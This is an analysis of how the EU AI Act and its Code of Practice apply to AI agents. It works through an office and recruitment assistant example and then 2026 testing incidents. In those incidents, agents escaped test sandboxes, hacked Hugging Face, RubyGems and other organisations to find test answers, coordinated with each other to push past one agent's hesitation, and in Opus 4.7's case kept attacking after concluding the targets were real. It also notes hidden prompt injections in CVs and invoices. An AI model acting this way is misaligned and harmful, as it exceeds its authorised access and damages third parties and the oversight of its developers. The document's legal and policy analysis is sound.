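A leaked salary isn't on this list. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives privacy as an example. But a risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. One assistant's mistake would not meet that standard, but a weakness in a popular model might if it made thousands of assistants leak personal data.

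To identify these risks, developers consider a long list of possible sources. The table applies some of them to the office assistant.

| Type of source | Entry in the Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Processing several modalities | It can read a scanned invoice |
| Capability | Using tools, including computer use | It knows how to search a mailbox |
| Capability | Operating autonomously | It can settle a dispute without help |
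| Propensity | Hallucinating | It tends to guess an amount it can't read |
| Affordance | Access to tools | It has a login for the mailbox |
| Affordance | Level of human oversight | It can send email without approval |

The Code divides autonomy, like tool use, into a capability (what a model can do alone) and an affordance (how much people let it do alone). This avoids a problem in Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, which is meant to measure autonomy but partly measures ability.

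The Code counts versions with different tools or safeguards as the same model, so the meaning of "model" depends on context. When developers assess a risk, the word generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. When they compare two models, it means a single version of each.

A developer can skip external testing for a risk if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed and it knows of no difference between the two, including in affordances, that is likely to raise the risk materially. A model that didn't need external testing might therefore need it once it has access to a mailbox. Developers can also use a change in affordances as a trigger for quick tests.

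In full evaluations, testers must match the elicitation that likely misusers could achieve, as well as the scaffolding and tools expected in use. Expected use covers the setups the developer plans. It also covers setups that other companies already use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way. A developer that sells to makers of office assistants would struggle to justify testing its model without a mailbox, but it wouldn't have to reproduce a scaffold that a customer had built and told nobody about.

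The Code therefore makes much of the system part of the model's assessment, while leaving the duties with the model's developer. This arrangement does little to prevent ordinary mistakes, but it is probably the best available for the four specified risks, since few companies that build office software could properly test a model for biological weapons risks.

### The Commission's position on agents

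The European Commission says that the AI Act's definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover agents, which are not a separate category of AI under the Act. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it a system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities also apply to agents. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary".

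Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) largely accept this reading in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They think the Act deliberately leaves "agent" undefined, because a law that named particular designs would need constant updating. In their view, when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately, often with a different company responsible for each.

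They also argue that a company's legal duties depend on the field its agent works in, the actions the agent takes and whose rights it affects, and depend little on the agent's design, since most agents use similar loops. They therefore advise companies to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Items on this list can also make other laws apply, including those on data protection and the security of digital products.

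Nannini and colleagues' main objection concerns agents that change after release. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that it meets the Act's requirements. That assessment can cover some later changes if the company plans for them, but an unplanned change that affects compliance can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. An agent that keeps notes or learns from feedback may change gradually without anyone altering its software. If the company can't trace those changes, it can't tell whether it is still selling the system it assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes can't currently comply with the Act.

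For example, a recruitment assistant might save notes about which applicants managers chose to interview. After a few months, the notes could lead it to favour graduates of one university, even though its model and tools had not changed since it was sold. The objection is strong here, but it depends on the change being "untraceable". A company could log every note, delete the notes regularly or rerun the same test applications each week. These measures might make compliance possible, though they would make the assistant less flexible.

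Gardhouse and colleagues' broader criticism is that the Act assumes a product has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. They describe Anthropic's experiments in which Claude ran a small office shop. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The people around the agent affected its performance, so a test in one office was a poor guide to how it would perform in another. The example supports their criticism of the assumption that risks stay stable, although the Act wouldn't class an office shop as high-risk.

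They also doubt that the Act's requirement for "accuracy" suits agents. An image classifier either identifies a picture correctly or doesn't, but an agent that allocates scarce housing or ranks job applicants has to balance several aims, and no single decision is clearly right. The requirement is therefore incomplete for agents, but it still has some use because testers could check parts of the work, such as whether the agent reads qualifications correctly or ranks two applications differently when only the names differ.

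Another of their criticisms, which is harder to answer, is that a model's developer can't foresee every combination of tools that customers will connect to it, while the customers know little about the model's weaknesses. A 2026 amendment to the Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, partly addresses this. If a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, that company becomes its provider, and the original provider must share documentation and known limitations and give access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

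The two papers differ mainly in their recommendations. Nannini and colleagues set out 12 steps for complying with the existing rules, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues think lawmakers need to change their approach soon. The Commission could address some of the criticism with guidance on memory and tools, but a small company would still lack knowledge that only a model's developer has.

### The office assistant, and the same assistant for recruitment

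Suppose a software company builds the office assistant on a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations and sells the assistant for handling invoices and email. The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the model's developer has the corresponding duties. The assistant is an AI system that interacts with people, so the transparency rules apply when it writes to suppliers. It isn't high-risk, because the Act doesn't list handling invoices as a sensitive use. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about accounting agents, unless the agent also judges people's creditworthiness.

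The software company's description of its product could change this. Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the draft guidelines on general-purpose systems that the Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limited its purpose and excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials suggested that those uses were feasible and foreseeable. An assistant advertised for "any office task" might therefore be high-risk from the start, since sorting job applications is an obvious office task.

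Now suppose the company sells the same assistant to screen job applicants. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if they have little influence on a decision. But the Commission rejects this exception for a tool that searches CVs and produces a shortlist, because it materially affects who gets considered.

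| Change to the invoice assistant | Model's category | Assistant's category |
|---|---|---|
| The company removes all its tools | Same | Same |
| The company connects it to the bank account | Same | Same |
| The company sells it to screen job applicants | Same | High-risk |

High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. An assistant that screens job applicants today already counts as high-risk, but most of the rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply to it.

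A customer could also make this change on its own. If an employer bought the assistant for invoices and then used it to rank applicants, the employer would become its provider under the Act. If the software company had clearly forbidden such uses, it would not have to help the employer. The employer would be responsible for the accuracy and security of a system it hadn't built, even though it couldn't inspect the underlying model.

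Classifying systems by use makes sense because an unfair ranking can cost someone a job, and the applicant usually can't see how the system reached it or choose a different system. But this classification is a poor guide to what an agent with powerful tools might do. An applicant could hide instructions in a CV telling the assistant to rank them first, and a supplier could hide instructions in an invoice telling the assistant to pay a different bank account. From December 2027, the Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems will apply to the CV assistant. The Act has no equivalent requirement for the invoice assistant, although other laws may require its maker or the company using it to protect it.

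## The 2026 testing incidents and the limits of the legal categories

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models and systems that someone sells or puts to use. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and the model behind the most serious break-in was never meant for sale. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

### What happened during the tests

OpenAI disclosed the most serious incident on 21 July. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full capabilities. They left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login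 details for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) had earlier reported that the agents also got into four accounts on other online services.

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. It was not Astra, the model OpenAI later rated Critical for cybersecurity. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages and divided up the work. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Many agents carried on for days after finding an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

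OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to three organisations. In each run, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network, and its instructions said that it had no internet access. The effects varied:

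- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If staff had read a random sample of 300 transcripts, they would have had a 1.3% chance of seeing any of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

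Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had false information about its surroundings. This seems fair for much of what happened, but it doesn't fully explain Opus 4.7's behaviour. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack anyway. The internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, since the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

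Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test conducted by Irregular, the contractor also involved in Anthropic's incidents. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Irregular said it had notified the laboratories concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

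In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed further incidents from tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

### RubyGems

An earlier incident involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. In May, its maintainers suspended new registrations because of apparently malicious activity, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Nobody publicly connected the activity with OpenAI until September, when three independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

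The researchers found hundreds of suspicious packages and attempts to steal access keys, though it isn't clear whether any attempt succeeded. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible reasons why OpenAI had apparently not told RubyGems about the attack. Either the company still couldn't find it in its own logs, or it knew and chose to say nothing. He considers both bad. A stricter reporting duty would help only with the second, so the first needs a different remedy.

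| When it happened | Model | Who was affected | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | Three organisations | Anthropic's statement, 30 July |
| May | Gemini | Three companies | Press report and Google's confirmation, September |
| May | OpenAI agents | RubyGems | Outside researchers, September |
| July | An OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face and four accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |

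### Two readings of the Act

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development activity before a model's release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers conclude from these exclusions that the Act doesn't cover the tests in which these incidents happened. On this reading, a developer's duties begin when it offers the model to customers in the EU.

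The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. It says the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Article 55 supports this view, because it covers systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission, which can apply before training starts, would also make little sense if developers had no duties until release.

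Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the Commission has the powers it needs. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure. He calls the Act "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market, and finds no clear consensus on how the powers apply to a model still in testing.

Each reading leaves part of the Act hard to explain. If the duties start only at release, there is little reason for Article 55 to mention development. If they always start with training, the exclusion for research models has very little effect on the most powerful ones. A compromise would be to hold a developer who releases a model responsible for the risks it took during development as well, while leaving a model that never goes on sale outside the Act.

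Under this compromise, the Act would oddly cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part in the Hugging Face case, but not the research model that did most of the damage, because that model was never on sale. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) notes that Sol was already publicly available, so the exclusion for models used before release is a weak defence. Reducing Sol's safeguards for the test doesn't help OpenAI much either, because the Code of Practice counts versions with different safeguards as the same model.

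For Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, the answer could depend on whether each model was on the EU market on the day of its test, although this makes no difference to the companies whose systems the models entered.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to models, test them and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine for a large developer is 3% of its yearly sales.

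The AI Office began by asking providers of the most advanced models for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

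Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the research exemption. Investigators would then focus more on whether the companies had foreseen the danger of running such tests than on the intrusions.

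All the intrusions happened before the enforcement powers began, which may complicate any attempt to fine a company for them. But OpenAI still hadn't filed a report on RubyGems in mid-September, after those powers had begun. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI had notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that it had filed no formal report about RubyGems. It also filed none about an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board.

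Whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident depends on what "serious" means. The Act's definition covers deaths and serious injuries, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention attempted theft of access keys. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but OpenAI could argue that its agents' use of RubyGems was not a serious breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

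*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also calls for better rules on sharing information. A broader duty to report would produce more reports of minor events, but the present duty relies heavily on the developer's judgement. The developer holds most of the evidence about what its agents did and has the most to lose from calling an incident serious.

### Why "on the market" is a poor boundary for agents

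The date of sale is a sensible boundary for most products. A toaster with a dangerous fault can't hurt a customer while it is still in the factory. The same is true of a language model that only produces text for its developer's staff to read. But an agent with internet access can affect other people as soon as someone runs it, even before it is sold.

This applies to ordinary software too. Suppose the company that makes the office assistant tests it before launch on a copy of a real mailbox. The test environment should block outgoing email but doesn't, and the assistant sends 50 suppliers the wrong bank details. The suppliers face the same risk of misdirected payments as they would after launch, even though the assistant isn't on the market and has no users.

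Other laws deal with this by regulating risky tests separately. For example, medicines need approval for clinical trials long before anyone can sell them. The AI Act's research exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The developers in most of these incidents thought they were running simulations, so the tests became real only by accident. The UK institute's test is harder to classify, because the targets were simulated but the internet access was real and deliberate.

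The Act's division between providers and deployers doesn't fit easily either. Irregular ran tests for several laboratories, so the same weakness in its procedures affected models from more than one developer. Irregular didn't make the models or sell a product built on them. A regulator could perhaps treat it as a deployer, but most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a hacking exercise isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

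There is still a good reason for a research exemption: developers run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and heavy paperwork could lead them to test less. A narrower rule could keep the exemption for contained experiments and apply the duties whenever an agent might reach third-party systems. It would need to cover accidental access, since otherwise a developer who wrongly believes a test is contained would claim the exemption.

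### Comparing the remedies

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers withdrawing a model from the market one of the AI Act's strongest powers, but he notes that a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Withdrawal would have achieved nothing against OpenAI's research model, which was never on the market and which OpenAI had already deactivated. Benifei favours clearer rules and fines large enough to deter companies. Regulators can fine a company that has no product to withdraw, but a fine would still depend on whether the Act covers testing, which is disputed.

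Liability law would make developers pay for the harm. Gori discusses the EU's new Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

The directive would do little for the victims of these incidents in any case. It compensates individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't use it to recover its own losses. Like the AI Act, it applies only to products that have been placed on the market or put into service, and for the directive this must have happened after 9 December 2026. A negligence claim under national law need not depend on whether the model was on sale, but the victim would have to show that the developer had been careless, which could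 be difficult without its internal records. OpenAI's published account would help Hugging Face show this, because OpenAI acknowledges in it that in late May, more than a month before the break-in, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting disallowed internet access.

Computer-misuse law also applies whether or not a product is on the market, and it prohibits unauthorised access, but intent would be difficult to establish. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires countries to punish intentional access without permission, and the American and British laws also require intent. The law doesn't treat an agent as a person who can commit a crime, and the staff who started these tests don't appear to have wanted an agent to enter anyone else's systems. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against someone who knew an agent was attacking a real company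 and let it continue.

These laws mostly apply after the damage has happened. Pandit suggests that regulators could also restrict models' internet access until developers have fixed the safety problems. This would directly address the danger, but it would make some tests less realistic, including those meant to show what an attacker with internet access could do.

Clearer instructions would cost less, and Anthropic thinks that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if its prompt had explained which systems were part of the exercise. The UK institute's prompt identified the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol still used outside accounts and services without permission, so developers also need technical limits and live monitoring. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data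 transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.
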